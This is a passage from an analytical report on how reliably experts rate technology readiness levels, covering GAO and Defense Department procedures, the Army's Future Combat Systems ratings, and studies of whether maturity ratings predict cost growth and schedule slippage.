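Technology reused in a new setting is hard to rate even where the rule is strict. NASA's handbook reserves level 9 for an identical unit in an identical configuration and environment. If only the configuration changes, the unit falls to level 5. Yet a NASA interviewee still asked whether replacing a single part lowers a level 9 vehicle's rating. The Department of Defense gives the example of a helmet-mounted display that projects images onto the retina. Armored vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots had tried prototypes, which the department counts as level 6. For level 7, it wants a test with infantry soldiers, who would carry the display on foot through combat and bad weather. A rater who had the vehicle crews in mind could fairly argue that the display had already worked in its operational environment.

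How much testing is required is also open to interpretation. A risk manager at Bombardier said that when reviewers have read the same definition, one asks for a physical test while another says that a simulation will do. For a new ship's hull, designers normally rely on computer models, small-scale models in a towing tank and tests of subsystems on land, but the Department of Defense says that a large departure from existing hulls usually needs a full-scale prototype. Raters who agree about the towing-tank results may still disagree about whether the hull is a large departure.

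GAO asks for enough repetitions to reach the required statistical significance, without setting a number. If a device works 90 percent of the time, the chance of 29 successes in a row is $0.9^{29}\approx 0.047$, so it takes 29 straight successes to show with 95 percent confidence that the device works more often than that. Building a ship 29 times is impractical. GAO accepts that engineers must judge how much data is enough, since a design with a generous margin needs much less than a marginal one. But raters may also disagree about the size of the margin.

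### GAO's five steps

GAO wrote its guide between 2013 and 2019, with help from more than 180 experts, to make assessments more consistent across the government. The table lists the guide's five steps and the kind of error each one addresses.

| Step | Main rules | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan and choose the team | Fix the definitions and the standard of evidence in advance; use experts from outside the program | Scatter (definitions) and shared bias (outside experts) |
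| 2. Identify the critical technologies | Go through a full breakdown of the system; record why technologies were left out | Mostly shared bias, since familiar technologies tend to drop off the list |
| 3. Rate them | Agree on sufficient evidence; interview test officials; check the test hardware and environment | Both |
| 4. Report | Cite the evidence precisely; attach management's response and any dissent | Neither directly, but a reader can see a disagreement |
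| 5. Use the findings | Find a substitute, plan further development, or revise the cost and schedule | Neither; the step limits the damage |

Step 1 calls for a team of three to five experts. GAO bases the number on the range of technologies under review, but team size also affects reliability. With the single-rater reliability of 0.21 from Townes's pilot, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.44 for three raters and 0.57 for five. With the 0.47 derived from the implementation-research checklist, it gives 0.73 and 0.82. These figures assume that every member can rate every technology. A team of five chosen to cover five fields may have only one person who can judge each technology well, and its reliability is then closer to that of a single rater.

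GAO suggests recruiting the outside experts from laboratories, universities, other parts of the agency or among retired staff, and asks for signed statements of independence. If a field is too small to supply outsiders, it suggests having a separate review board check the team's work. It also accepts self-assessments by project staff between the formal reviews, because they cost little and help managers spot problems early. But GAO allows that a later formal review might only validate a program's existing self-assessments instead of starting again, which would probably keep the reviewers' ratings close to the program's own.

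Outside experts still depend largely on the program manager's evidence. GAO's best protection against a selective record is step 3, in which the team interviews the people who ran the tests and verifies that the hardware and the environment were acceptable. These interviews could reveal a failure that a summary omitted. If the evidence is too thin, the team can ask for more or decline to assign a level.

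Step 2 matters because a technology left off the list gets no rating. GAO has found that officials leave out technologies they know well from earlier systems, even when the new use differs. To prevent this, it offers two sets of questions. One set covers novelty, such as whether engineers have modified the technology or put it in a new environment. The other covers consequences, such as whether a gap in understanding could raise the cost. A technology with a "yes" in each set is a candidate for the list. The questions should make different teams' lists more alike, and they make it harder to leave out a familiar technology without giving a reason.

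When the manager and the team can't agree on a level, the report includes both views and the evidence for each. A senior official then certifies the result or explains a dissent. Reporting both views preserves information that a single number would leave out. For example, a decision-maker who sees "level 6, with one expert at level 5 because the test omitted vibration" can ask about vibration.

The support for these rules comes from expert opinion and GAO's studies of particular programs. GAO reports no trial in which two teams rated the same technologies and only one followed the rules. The closest thing to a test of the whole procedure is a 2011 study by Nazanin Azizian and colleagues. According to Olechowski and colleagues, it found no significant correlation between holding a formal assessment and either system quality or program performance. This result doesn't show how well raters agree,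 and it is only weak evidence against the procedure, because many other things affect a program's performance and agencies may assess their riskiest programs most carefully.

### Incentives to rate high

GAO describes optimism as "pervasive in acquisition programs" and gives several reasons for it. Managers may believe that lessons from earlier projects will be enough for them to succeed, and so look less closely at immature technologies. They may also knowingly accept an immature technology because its promised performance wins the funding. Contractors' managers have a similar motive, particularly before the government awards a contract. The Department of Defense repeats this warning in its guidebook.

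Pressure can also affect a rating after the experts have started work. GAO mentions anecdotal reports that managers and developers have influenced ratings to protect a budget or schedule. It points out that agencies judge managers on whether they deliver within budget, on time and to specification, which increases the risk of "unnecessary compromises". At this point it recommends only that organizations read the reports with vigilance and professional judgment. The experts GAO consulted said that an assessment can also protect managers from others who want to force an immature technology into their program.

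The consequences of failing a review add to the pressure. At BP, a project that wants to go ahead with a technology below the required level must get 15 signatures, including those of engineers, outside verifiers and vice presidents. This makes the exception hard to abuse, but it also makes arguing a doubtful 5 up to a 6 far less work than reporting the 5 and collecting the signatures. None of the other companies in the interviews had a formal waiver procedure, although falling short at a review was common. Neither the interviews nor the survey measured how far any of these incentives moves a rating, which would require comparing managers' ratings with independent ones.

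### The Defense Department's version

The Department of Defense's advisory 2023 guidebook adopts GAO's five steps. It gives the program manager a large role in a process described as "independent". The manager assigns the experts, with higher-level approval, briefs them on the program, proposes the critical technologies, supplies the test evidence and prepares the final report. The manager also provides "examples and instructions" for deciding whether a technology has worked in a relevant environment.

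Such instructions will probably reduce scatter, since the experts start with the same idea of what counts. But lenient examples would also bias the experts in the same direction.

The guidebook does include some safeguards. The experts write their own findings, which go into the report. The manager may attach a memo that disagrees with them but has no stated power to rewrite them. The office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering comments on the plan, reviews the list of technologies, and tells the deciding official whether it thinks they have worked in a relevant environment. Some large programs undergo a separate independent technical risk assessment. These programs must still document the maturity of their critical technologies, but they don't have to write the report.

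Under the department's earlier guidance, an independent review team conducted the assessment. The 2011 edition, *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance*, gave that job to the program manager, with help from independent experts, and the 2023 edition keeps much of that arrangement. This saves time because the manager has the best access to the evidence, but it also puts the person with the most to lose in charge of the inputs.

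There is now an edition dated February 2025. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the government, links to it and treats technology readiness as one of five things to check before a system goes into use. The others are whether manufacturers can produce the system, whether buyers have committed to it, whether it meets a funded requirement, and whether troops are willing and able to use it. Rating these separately may remove some of the disagreement between raters, since a rater worried about manufacturing no longer has to reflect that by lowering the technology's readiness level.

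### Calculators

A TRL calculator is a standard set of questions, usually in a spreadsheet, whose answers determine the level. The Air Force and the Department of Energy both have one. The Department of Energy's version also covers manufacturing and program management and, for plants that treat radioactive waste, the maturity of the whole process.

GAO found experts divided over calculators. Supporters said that fixed questions make ratings repeatable and technologies easier to compare. Opponents feared that people would tick boxes instead of thinking about the evidence. Both could be right. Fixed questions can reduce scatter among ratings because raters all weigh the same considerations. They do little to correct a bias that raters share, since optimistic engineers can answer every question optimistically.

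Whether calculators reduce scatter also depends on how they add up the answers. Suppose a technology deserves a level, the calculator has ten questions for that level, and every answer must be "yes". Two raters each answer any given question correctly 95 percent of the time, independently. They will match on about 90 percent of the questions. But each rater passes the technology only $0.95^{10}\approx 60$ percent of the time, so they match on the overall result only

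$$0.60^2+0.40^2\approx 52\text{ percent}$$

of the time. A calculator that tolerates one or two "no" answers would do much better, at the price of letting through a technology with a real gap. High agreement on single questions, such as the language model's in the robotics test, therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on the level.

GAO gives no figures on whether calculators improve agreement. The closest measurement comes from the checklist for health and social programs, but its raters and cases differed from those in Townes's pilot, so the checklist's own effect is unknown.

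### Rating privately before discussion

In GAO's procedure, the team considers the evidence, reaches a consensus and assigns a level. In its rules for this step, GAO does not ask members to write down their own ratings first. In the Delphi method, a forecasting technique that the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts first give estimates anonymously, then see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own.

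The statistical argument for it concerns correlated errors. If each of $k$ raters has scatter variance $\sigma^2$, and any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the most senior person on a team of four speaks first and the others drift toward that view until the team's errors correlate at 0.5, the variance of their average rating is 0.625 of a single rater's, compared with 0.25 if their errors were independent. The average is then only as precise as one from 1.6 independent raters.

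Discussion helps because one member may know about a failed test that the others don't. A team can keep this benefit by rating privately, talking, and then rating privately again. The private rounds mainly protect against scatter and deference. They would not remove a bias that members already have, though a junior expert might find it easier to write down a low number than to defend it in front of the program's staff.

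Nobody in the interviews described such a procedure, and GAO and the Department of Defense offer no data on it for maturity ratings. Olechowski and colleagues suggested in 2015 that researchers study the conversations and negotiations through which review meetings arrive at a level. Private first ratings would be the cheapest way to do so. An agency that kept them would have several independent ratings of each technology from every formal assessment, and could calculate how reliable its ratings are from reviews it already pays for.

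## Defense programs rated by their own managers and by independent reviewers

A formal assessment usually ends in one agreed level for each technology, so outsiders rarely see a manager's rating next to a reviewer's. The Army's Future Combat Systems program, which ran from 2003 to 2009, is an exception. Congress required GAO to report on it every year, and GAO's reports include ratings by the program office, by outside reviewers, and by a team comparing rival designs.

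Through its Future Combat Systems program, the Army wanted to equip whole brigades with new vehicles, drones, sensors and missiles joined by a wireless network. It planned 18 systems and later cut the number to 14. The vehicles would have light armor, and their crews would survive by finding and hitting the enemy first. The Army estimated the cost at about $160 billion. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an Army-funded after-action study, describes the program as the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned.

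### Six years of ratings

In April 2003, a month before development began, the Army projected that 87 percent of the critical technologies would be at level 6 by 2005. By April 2005 the projection for that year had fallen to 31 percent, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). The new figures came from an Army research office outside the program, and GAO treats them as independent. The reviewers rated 18 of 49 technologies, or 37 percent, at level 6. GAO does not explain why this differs from the 31 percent, but the first forecast was far too high by either figure.

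The reviewers expected 22 of the 49 technologies to be at level 6 by 2006. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reports that the program office did the rating itself that year, with no independent review, and claimed that 35 of 46 technologies were at level 6.

In July 2007 the count fell to 32 of 44. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), the Army had lowered three ratings over the previous year. One was for the active protection system, which shoots down incoming rockets before they hit a vehicle, and two were for WIN-T, a battlefield communications network that another Army program was developing. The Army had expected 80 percent of the technologies to be at level 6 by then, but 73 percent were.

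In 2008, independent reviewers questioned three more level 6 ratings for radio network technologies: a radio for ground vehicles, the protocols that let radios form a network on the move, and a wideband signal for carrying large amounts of data. The reviewers suggested that the Army strengthen its case. In its ratings for that year, the Army kept the radio at 6 but put the protocols and the wideband signal at 5.

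By January 2009 the Army rated 40 of 44 technologies at level 6 or higher, but reviewers had not yet validated 13 of those ratings, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009). Reviewers had therefore accepted at most 27, fewer than the 32 the Army had claimed 18 months earlier.

| Date | Who rated | On the list | Level 6 or higher | Level 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | Army, with an independent review team | 32 | 8 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
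| April 2005 | Reviewers outside the program office | 49 | 18 (37%) | 0 |
| August 2006 | Program office alone | 46 | 35 (76%) | 1 (2%) |
| July 2007 | Army, without independent review | 44 | 32 (73%) | 2 (5%) |
| January 2009 | Army, with 13 ratings awaiting validation | 44 | 40 (91%) | 3 (7%) |

The Army responded publicly to GAO's 2009 report the day after the report's date. *GAO report mischaracterizes Army efforts on FCS* (Lopez, 2009), an article from the Army's news service, quotes Lieutenant General Ross Thompson: "We think the technologies are where they need to be." Thompson said that independent experts had verified 35 of the 44 technologies at level 6, that five more were under evaluation, and that the last four would follow by June. This fits GAO's count of 27 if reviewers approved eight more technologies between January and March. Thompson also rejected GAO's complaint that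 the Army had demonstrated too little, citing 178 test events in 2008 and 203 for 2009, though the number of tests does not establish a technology's maturity level.

The Defense Department cancelled the program later in 2009, and some of its efforts carried on as follow-on programs.

### Matching the ratings one by one

GAO published the 2005 reviewers' rating of each technology and the year they expected it to reach level 6. It later published the Army's own ratings for 2007 and 2008. Comparing these lists technology by technology shows more than the totals do.

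Based on the reviewers' expected dates, 36 of 49 technologies, or 73 percent, would reach level 6 by 2007. The Army's rating in July 2007 was 32 of 44, also 73 percent. The program office's claim of 76 percent in 2006 was therefore about a year ahead of what the reviewers expected. The office overstated maturity while the Pentagon was deciding what to fund, but by less than the jump from 18 to 35 suggests.

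The individual ratings match less well than the totals. Of the 44 technologies still on the list in 2007, the reviewers had expected 32 to be at level 6 and the Army rated 32 there, but only 27 were on both lists. Five that the reviewers expected to reach level 6 had not, including the software that prioritizes network traffic, and five others reached it earlier than expected, including the high-density batteries. The reviewers' forecasts and the Army's ratings agree on whether a technology had reached level 6 in 77 percent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. Some of the disagreement is ordinary forecasting error, since the reviewers were predicting two years ahead.

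The table follows nine of the technologies.

| Technology | Reviewers, April 2005 | Year they expected level 6 | Army, 2007 | Army, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducted fan for a small drone | 4 | 2006 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-domain guard (network security) | 4 | 2008 | 6 | 6 |
| High-density batteries | 5 | 2008 | 6 | 6 |
| Active protection system | 5 | 2008 | 5 | 6 |
| Threat warning sensor | 4–5 | 2009 | 4 | 6 |
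| Lightweight armor | 5 | 2008 | 5 | 6 |
| Mobile networking protocols | 5 | 2007 | 6 | 5 |
| Wideband radio signal | 5 | 2007 | 6 | 5 |
| Software for sharing airspace | 5 | 2008 | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers were optimistic too. They projected that 47 of 49 technologies (96 percent) would reach level 6 by the end of 2008. The Army claimed 91 percent in January 2009, and later reviewers had accepted at most 61 percent. Some of the 13 ratings still awaiting review were probably sound, so the true share may well have been between 61 and 91 percent.

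### What a share of mature technologies depends on

Officials described the program's progress by the share of its critical technologies that were mature. If $L$ is the list of critical technologies, $x_i$ the level of technology $i$, and $m$ the lowest level that counts as mature, the share is

$$S=\frac{\#\{i\in L : x_i\ge m\}}{|L|}.$$

Optimism can raise this share through the ratings $x_i$, the pass mark $m$ or the list $L$. A forecast of the share also depends on when the forecaster expects each $x_i$ to rise. All four factors had effects in the Army's program, but the effects differed greatly in size.

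### Who rates, and what they rate

The last independent review placed 18 technologies at level 6, and the program office's own rating added 17 more. The reviewers had expected about four of these 17 to reach level 6 by 2006. The change of rater might explain the other 13, though some of them may have matured faster than expected. GAO could not tell whether the technologies had progressed faster or the office had rated them more generously, because it had no independent rating from 2006 to compare with the office's.

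The office made a different kind of error with the active protection system. In 2006 it rated the system at level 6, based on a concept that the program did not select. A trade study of competing designs put the chosen one, from Raytheon, at level 5, and the Army corrected the rating to 5 in 2007. Both ratings may have been fair judgments of different hardware, but a reader of the 2006 list could not have known that the office had rated a different design.

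This problem returned in January 2009. The Army had demonstrated active protection against short-range threats such as rocket-propelled grenades, and again rated the system at level 6. But it had postponed the demonstration against antitank missiles, an original requirement, until 2011 or 2012. The postponement probably also explains why the threat warning sensor rose from level 4 to level 6 in a year, although the Army had expected that to take until 2010.

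The lightweight armor rose to level 6 in the same way. The Army tested a version meant only for prototypes, and the armor for the first production vehicles was due to reach level 6 in 2012. Reviewers could therefore have correctly validated the 2009 rating while the production armor was still years from level 6.

### Generous readings of a demonstration

The ducted fan, which lifts a small drone, went from level 4 to level 6. Program officials told GAO that a single demonstration in demanding conditions had convinced the Army's leaders. The definition of level 6 does not require repeated tests, so one success can be enough, even though it is weak evidence of reliability.

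In GAO's earlier list, the 2005 independent reviewers expected the ducted fan to reach level 6 in 2006, which does not support GAO's description of the fan as a leap they had not anticipated. The cross-domain guard, which protects information passing through the network, is a better example. The program office moved it from level 4 to level 6 about two years before the reviewers expected it to reach that level. The Army still counted it as a risk because it would be hard to certify and to fit within the vehicles' limits on space, weight and power.

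Other technologies reached level 6 in test conditions that a stricter rater might have rejected. Engineers had fired the 120-millimeter cannon from a fixed stand, but not from a turret or a vehicle, and program officials could not be sure that a vehicle would withstand the blast. The engines that met the required power for their size had not run at the power levels the vehicles needed. A rater who requires only a working cannon or engine would rate both at 6, while one who requires them to work under the stresses of the vehicle would rate them at 5. The Department of Defense's guidebook allows this kind of disagreement, and a program office with a schedule to keep has a reason to choose the more lenient reading.

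### Dates

The forecasts were further off than the ratings. In 2003 the Army expected lightweight armor and the high-density batteries to reach level 6 within the year. Two years later the reviewers had moved both dates to 2008. The forecast date for the network-priority software slipped from 2004 to 2007, and the software was still at level 5 in July 2007.

Projected dates for reaching a readiness level are much harder for reviewers to check than the level itself, because they rest on a plan rather than a completed test. According to GAO, the Army revised its projections many times, and each revision had almost all of the technologies at level 6 by 2009, in time for the program's preliminary design review. This pattern suggests that planners worked backward from the review, since estimates based on the work remaining on each technology would probably have shown more of them reaching level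 6 after it.

The deadline also had legal weight, because in 2006 Congress ordered a review to decide whether the program should continue, and the Pentagon had to determine whether every critical technology was at least at level 6. Between July 2007 and January 2009 the Army raised its ratings of ten technologies to level 6 and lowered its ratings of two. These changes are consistent with both real progress and pressure to meet the deadline.

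### A lower pass mark

The choice of pass mark mattered more than anything else. In January 2009, 91 percent of the program's technologies were mature by the Army's standard of level 6, but only 7 percent were mature by GAO's standard of level 7. The different standards could produce this gap without anyone misjudging a technology.

Pentagon policy accepted technology readiness level 6 at the start of development and preferred level 7. GAO asks for level 7, partly because costs had grown much more in programs that began with immature technologies. The Army's engineers stopped tracking a technology once it reached level 6, and regarded the remaining work as fitting it into the system. GAO replied that adapting a technology to the space, weight and power available in a vehicle is much of what level 7 means.

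The Army also applied its standard late. GAO wanted technologies to be mature when development began in 2003, while program officials said they needed level 6 only by the critical design review, scheduled for 2011. The Army thought a later date would help it avoid building in technology that would soon be out of date. That is a reasonable argument for accepting the risk of immature technology, but the Army's 2006 figure of roughly 80 percent mature is still not comparable with the same figure from a program that had applied the standard at the start.

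In 2006 the Pentagon told GAO that it would judge progress by markers the program had set in its own plans. GAO warned that these markers could shift to match actual performance, and officials would find it harder to call progress unacceptable as they spent more money.

### A changing list, and the Columbia-class submarine

The Army repeatedly changed its list of technologies. The 2003 assessment covered 31 technology areas, one of which had two ratings. The Army then divided the areas into 54 technologies and stopped tracking five. The division alone changed the 2003 baseline. GAO first reported that 8 of 32 ratings (25 percent) were at level 6 or higher in 2003, but later reported 10 of 52 (19 percent) for the same date.

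In 2006 a working group recommended dropping three more technologies because it did not consider their use new or unique. Keeping them would have changed the share rated mature only slightly, from 76 percent to 71 percent (35 of 49) if all three were immature, or to 78 percent if all three were mature. In 2007 removals worked against the Army, because some of the technologies dropped were close to full maturity.

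Power distribution illustrates the larger drawback of removing technologies from the rated list. The 2005 reviewers rated it at level 5, and GAO reported in 2006 that it was one of the vehicle requirements posing technical and design challenges. By 2007 it was no longer on the list.

In December 2017, GAO published an audit of the Columbia class, a $126 billion program to build 12 submarines that carry nuclear missiles. *Using GAO’s Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (Oakley, 2018) summarizes the audit's central finding, that the Navy understated the technical risk because it defined critical technologies more narrowly than GAO's criteria do.

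Agreement statistics cannot detect disagreement over which technologies belong on the list. Suppose a program lists three technologies, all at level 7, and an auditor agrees with those ratings but thinks six others, all at level 5, should be listed too. Exact agreement on the technologies both rated is 100 percent, yet the program reports that all of its critical technologies are mature and the auditor reports that a third of them are.

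A narrow list can be justified because a formal assessment takes money and experts' time, and a list that includes every part makes the risky ones hard to spot, as may have happened on the BP project with more than 500 ratings. But the people who benefit from a short list usually write its first draft. An independent team that joins after the list is settled can correct the levels of the listed parts and still miss the largest risks if those were left off.

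### Two communications programs

The Army's vehicles also relied on technologies from other programs, and two of these had disputes over ratings of their own.

In 2007 the Army lowered its ratings for WIN-T, a communications network. Shortly before, the Office of the Secretary of Defense had declined to agree with part of WIN-T's readiness assessment. The program manager responded by updating the evidence to reaffirm the original estimates. Updating the evidence can be legitimate if the tests took place and the file was incomplete. But a manager who gathers evidence to defend a level already chosen is less likely to look for results that count against it. The Army's later downgrade suggests that the Office's doubts were justified.

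The Joint Tactical Radio System, or JTRS, was developing the vehicle radio that reviewers questioned in 2008. The Army's assessment for Future Combat Systems put the radios at level 6. The office building them disagreed, saying that the radio as a whole could not be at level 6 because three of the technologies inside it were not ready. The developer was the stricter rater, although people are usually expected to overrate their own work. Incentives may explain this, since the vehicle program needed a radio that looked ready and the radio office would have had to deliver one.

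The two offices may also have combined the parts' ratings differently. The radio office applied the weakest-link rule. An assessor who watched a complete radio work in a test could rate it at level 6 in good faith.

### Why the outside rating is not the truth

The record gives several reasons not to assume that the independent rating is correct and that the difference reflects the program's optimism.

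Independent reviewers also changed their ratings. In 2007 they refused to accept level 6 for the guidance of the mid-range munition, a precision weapon for the program's combat vehicles, but validated that level after the Army supplied more information. Either the first decision was too strict because the reviewers lacked evidence, or the second was too lenient. Independent reviewers rated the software for sharing airspace at level 6 in their first assessment and at level 5 in later ones. Since a technology seldom becomes less mature, at least one of those ratings was probably wrong, unless the requirements had changed in between.

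The "independent" reviews were also organized in different ways. The 2005 ratings came from an office of the Army, the service that wanted the program. In 2009 the program manager convened one review team and a Pentagon research office supplied the other. GAO notes that an independent team had evaluated the assessments before 2006, including the one behind the 87 percent forecast. That team may have checked only the levels, not the dates, but its review did not keep a badly optimistic forecast out of the record.

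Reviewers also depend on the program's evidence, so they may share its optimism. The gap between an inside and an outside rating measures only the optimism that the two do not share. If the manager's rating runs $b_m$ levels too high on average and the reviewer's runs $b_r$ too high, the average gap is

$$b_m-b_r,$$

which understates the manager's error whenever the reviewer is optimistic too. A manager who is one level too high and a reviewer who is half a level too high will differ by only half a level. If the reviewer is too strict, the gap overstates the manager's error.

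### Why audited programs are not a random sample

Congress ordered GAO to report on Future Combat Systems every year because of the program's cost, scope and technical challenges, and GAO called it high risk. The program had started development before its technologies were mature, under a tight schedule. Programs like this have more immature technologies to disagree about, and more money depends on the ratings. In a small program that uses proven parts, the manager has little to exaggerate and Congress has little reason to order an audit.

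Selective reporting can also make managers look more optimistic than they are. Suppose managers rate one level too high, exactly right and one level too low equally often, so their average error is zero. If auditors write up only the cases in which managers rated too high, the published record will show an average error of a full level. This can happen without anyone misreporting a case, because auditors have little reason to report on a program whose managers rated it too low.

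This second filter affects the yearly reports on Future Combat Systems less, because GAO had to publish whatever it found. The reports still single out striking cases, such as the ducted fan, which is a reason to compare the complete lists. Those lists show that the program office was about a year early in 2006, a smaller error than the individual cases suggest.

The reviews from 2007 onward were also biased, because they could only lower the Army's ratings. They examined technologies that the Army claimed were at level 6, and GAO describes no review of whether a technology at level 5 should have been rated higher. A rater who erred equally in both directions would still look optimistic under such checks. The 2005 reviewers did not have this bias because they rated the whole list.

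Estimates of the program's cost split in much the same way as the maturity ratings. In 2007 the Army estimated the cost at about $160 billion, while independent estimates ran from $203 billion to nearly $234 billion. The program was cancelled in 2009, before either disagreement was settled. The combat vehicles never went into production, so nobody learned how many of the 40 technologies at level 6 or higher would have worked in a finished vehicle.

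## Whether maturity ratings predict cost growth and delay

Some programs, unlike Future Combat Systems, have run long enough to show whether low initial ratings are associated with later overruns. If they are, ratings contain some information even when experts dispute them.

### GAO's two comparisons

GAO made the earlier comparison in *Best Practices* (1999). The auditors picked 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programs and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. They deliberately chose some weapon programs that had run into problems and some that had not. They asked the managers to rate in hindsight the maturity level each technology had reached when it entered a product. GAO had cost and schedule results for only four products, which contained 13 of the technologies.

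| Product | Levels at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | Two at 5, three at 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant antiarmor submunition | One at 2, four at 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | One at 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | Two at 8 | None | None |

GAO concluded that programs met their targets if their key technologies started at levels 6 to 8, and overran if they accepted technologies at 5 or below. The four products in the table fit this pattern perfectly, but that could easily happen by chance. If ratings were unrelated to overruns, there would still be a one in six chance that the two least mature products were the two that overran.

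Both successes were also commercial products. Leading firms launch a product after they finish developing its technology, while the Pentagon launches a program several years before that point. A weapon program therefore starts at lower maturity levels and has more time to overrun, regardless of how well its ratings predict overruns.

The Comanche offers a fairer comparison because its five technologies shared the same budget and management. The engine and rotor, which started at level 5, caused fewer problems. The infrared sensor and the integrated avionics started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had passed level 5.

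Three other weapon programs were too young in 1999 to have results, so their ratings are closer to forecasts. GAO judged the technologies of the Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down missiles, to be much less mature than those of the other two. By 2006, only one of the laser program's seven critical technologies was fully mature, according to GAO, and the program had raised its contract's cost ceiling. The Marines' amphibious assault vehicle, with three technologies at level 6, was within 15 percent of its estimates in 1999. It later had serious cost and reliability problems, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011.

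GAO reprinted the 1999 table in its 2020 guide as evidence that mature technologies lead to better outcomes. The same guide says that a readiness assessment identifies gaps, such as missing performance data, but does not measure risk. A separate risk assessment can then quantify those gaps.

For its 2006 report, GAO reviewed 52 weapon systems and used a stricter definition. A program counted as mature only if all its critical technologies had reached level 7 when development began, or level 6 for satellites, because testing in space is difficult. Development costs had grown 4.8 percent over the first full estimate in programs that started mature and 34.9 percent in the others. A year later GAO reported growth of 2.6 and 32.3 percent, though many of the programs were probably the same.

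Only three of the 30 programs in GAO's count (10 percent) started with mature technologies. GAO also weighted its averages by program cost. The Joint Strike Fighter and Future Combat Systems, which both began with immature technologies, made up 53 percent of the projected cost of the 26 programs whose growth GAO could track. The 34.9 percent may therefore describe those two better than a typical program. In GAO's figures for the cost of each weapon bought, the gap between immature and mature programs is about 26 percentage points with weighting and 17 without.

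The Pentagon objected that its own policy required only level 6. By that standard, 23 percent of the programs, or about seven, had started with mature technologies, and their development costs had grown by 18.8 percent. If all the programs were the same size, costs for the four that had reached level 6 but not 7 would have grown by between 29 and 37 percent, which is no better than the immature programs. This estimate is rough because the reported averages are weighted by program size.

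Level 6 may be too early to start development, or program offices may have rated doubtful 5s as 6s because 6 was the pass mark. GAO's data cannot distinguish between these explanations because, in most cases, GAO did not check the offices' ratings or their lists of critical technologies.

### Spacecraft schedules

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, used data on 28 NASA programs. They measured each program's slippage as the growth in its schedule relative to the first estimate:

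$$\text{slippage} = \frac{\text{final duration}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{first estimate}}.$$

A program's starting level was the average level of its components, weighted by each component's share of the cost and rounded down. A program averaging 4.62 counted as a 4.

| Starting level | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slippage | 78% | 57% | 20% | 19% | 7% |

Slippage falls at every step, and even the programs at level 8 ran late on average, so NASA's planners were optimistic at every level of maturity. Dubos and colleagues fitted the curve

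$$\text{average slippage} = 8.29\,e^{-0.56\times TRL},$$

under which each extra level cuts the expected slippage by about 43 percent. The curve has an $R^2$ of 0.94, meaning that it accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the five averages.

The starting level explains far less of the variation between individual programs than between group averages, because averaging removes the differences among programs that started at the same level. The worst slippage at each level was roughly two and a half times the average, while at least one program at every level finished almost on schedule. If the groups were equal in size, these ranges suggest that the starting level explains roughly 20 to 40 percent of the variation between individual programs, after an allowance for chance. The starting level is still a useful predictor, but a manager who reads 0.94 as the accuracy of a forecast for one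 spacecraft will greatly overestimate how accurate that forecast is.

The smooth curve also does not show that average slippage drops by 65 percent between levels 5 and 6 but by only 5 percent between levels 6 and 7. This pattern fits GAO's decision to accept level 6 for satellites, but there are only about six programs at each level, so a single late spacecraft could change it.

Dubos and colleagues suggest using the results to set schedule margins. A program starting at level 6 would need about 30 percent extra time for a 50 percent chance of finishing within its plan, and 43 percent for an 80 percent chance. For the second figure, they assumed for illustration that slippage follows a normal distribution, because they had too little data to check.

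### Weapon programs

Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), in *Empirical Assessment Of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, applied the same method to weapons programs. Of 128 programs in GAO's reports, 54 had enough data, and they drew 32 of these at random, eight each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and joint programs. They grouped the programs by technology maturity at the start and fitted curves in which delay and unit cost growth fall as maturity rises. Up to the design review, $R^2$ was 0.988 for delay and 0.991 for unit cost growth. Up to initial production, it was 0.925 for delay and 0.841 for unit cost growth.

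These are fits to grouped data, like the 0.94 for spacecraft. A later study did not find the same result for cost. In the dissertation *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, Katz found that meeting GAO's standard for technology maturity was associated with smaller schedule changes but not with smaller cost changes. Meeting GAO's standard for design maturity, which depends on the share of engineering drawings ready for release, was associated with smaller changes in both. Katz found no evidence that meeting the Pentagon's lower standards affected either. Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) published a journal article under the same title.

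Katz's cost finding conflicts with GAO's figures of 4.8 and 34.9 percent, but it is probably the safer guide to a typical program, since GAO's gap rests on about three mature programs and a few very expensive immature ones. But Kenley and El-Khoury (2012) point out in *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* that a manager whose schedule is slipping badly will spend more to catch up, and one whose costs are out of control will slow down. Immature technology could therefore cause problems in every program but lead to delay in some and cost growth in others.

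### The distance covered and the difficulty ahead

Kenley and El-Khoury sort the models by how much they assume. The weakest assumption is only that the levels are in order, so a technology at level 7 has fewer uncertain steps left than one at level 3. This is hard to dispute, and they think it is enough to support GAO's advice to mature technologies first. A regression of overruns on levels requires the strongest assumption, that a level measures the remaining risk.

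Kenley and El-Khoury find that assumption hard to defend, because a level records how far a technology has come and gives little information about how hard the next step will be. Two technologies at level 5 get the same forecast even if one needs a routine flight test and the other needs a new material. Edmund Conrow, whose earlier criticisms they report, argues that risk combines the chance of a problem with its consequences. A level may indicate something about the chance but nothing about the consequences.

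Kenley and El-Khoury also tested whether a technology's past speed predicts its later speed, using the time that 18 NASA aeronautical technologies took on each step. Technologies that were slow from level 2 to 3 were usually slow from 3 to 4, with a correlation of 0.91. But the time taken on the first three steps had almost no relation to the time from level 6 to 7, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.11. The time from level 6 to 7 also varied the most, so Pentagon programs that start at level 6 still have the least predictable step ahead of them. Kenley and El-Khoury suggest that this step is hard to predict because responsibility passes from NASA's laboratories to large programs and their contractors.

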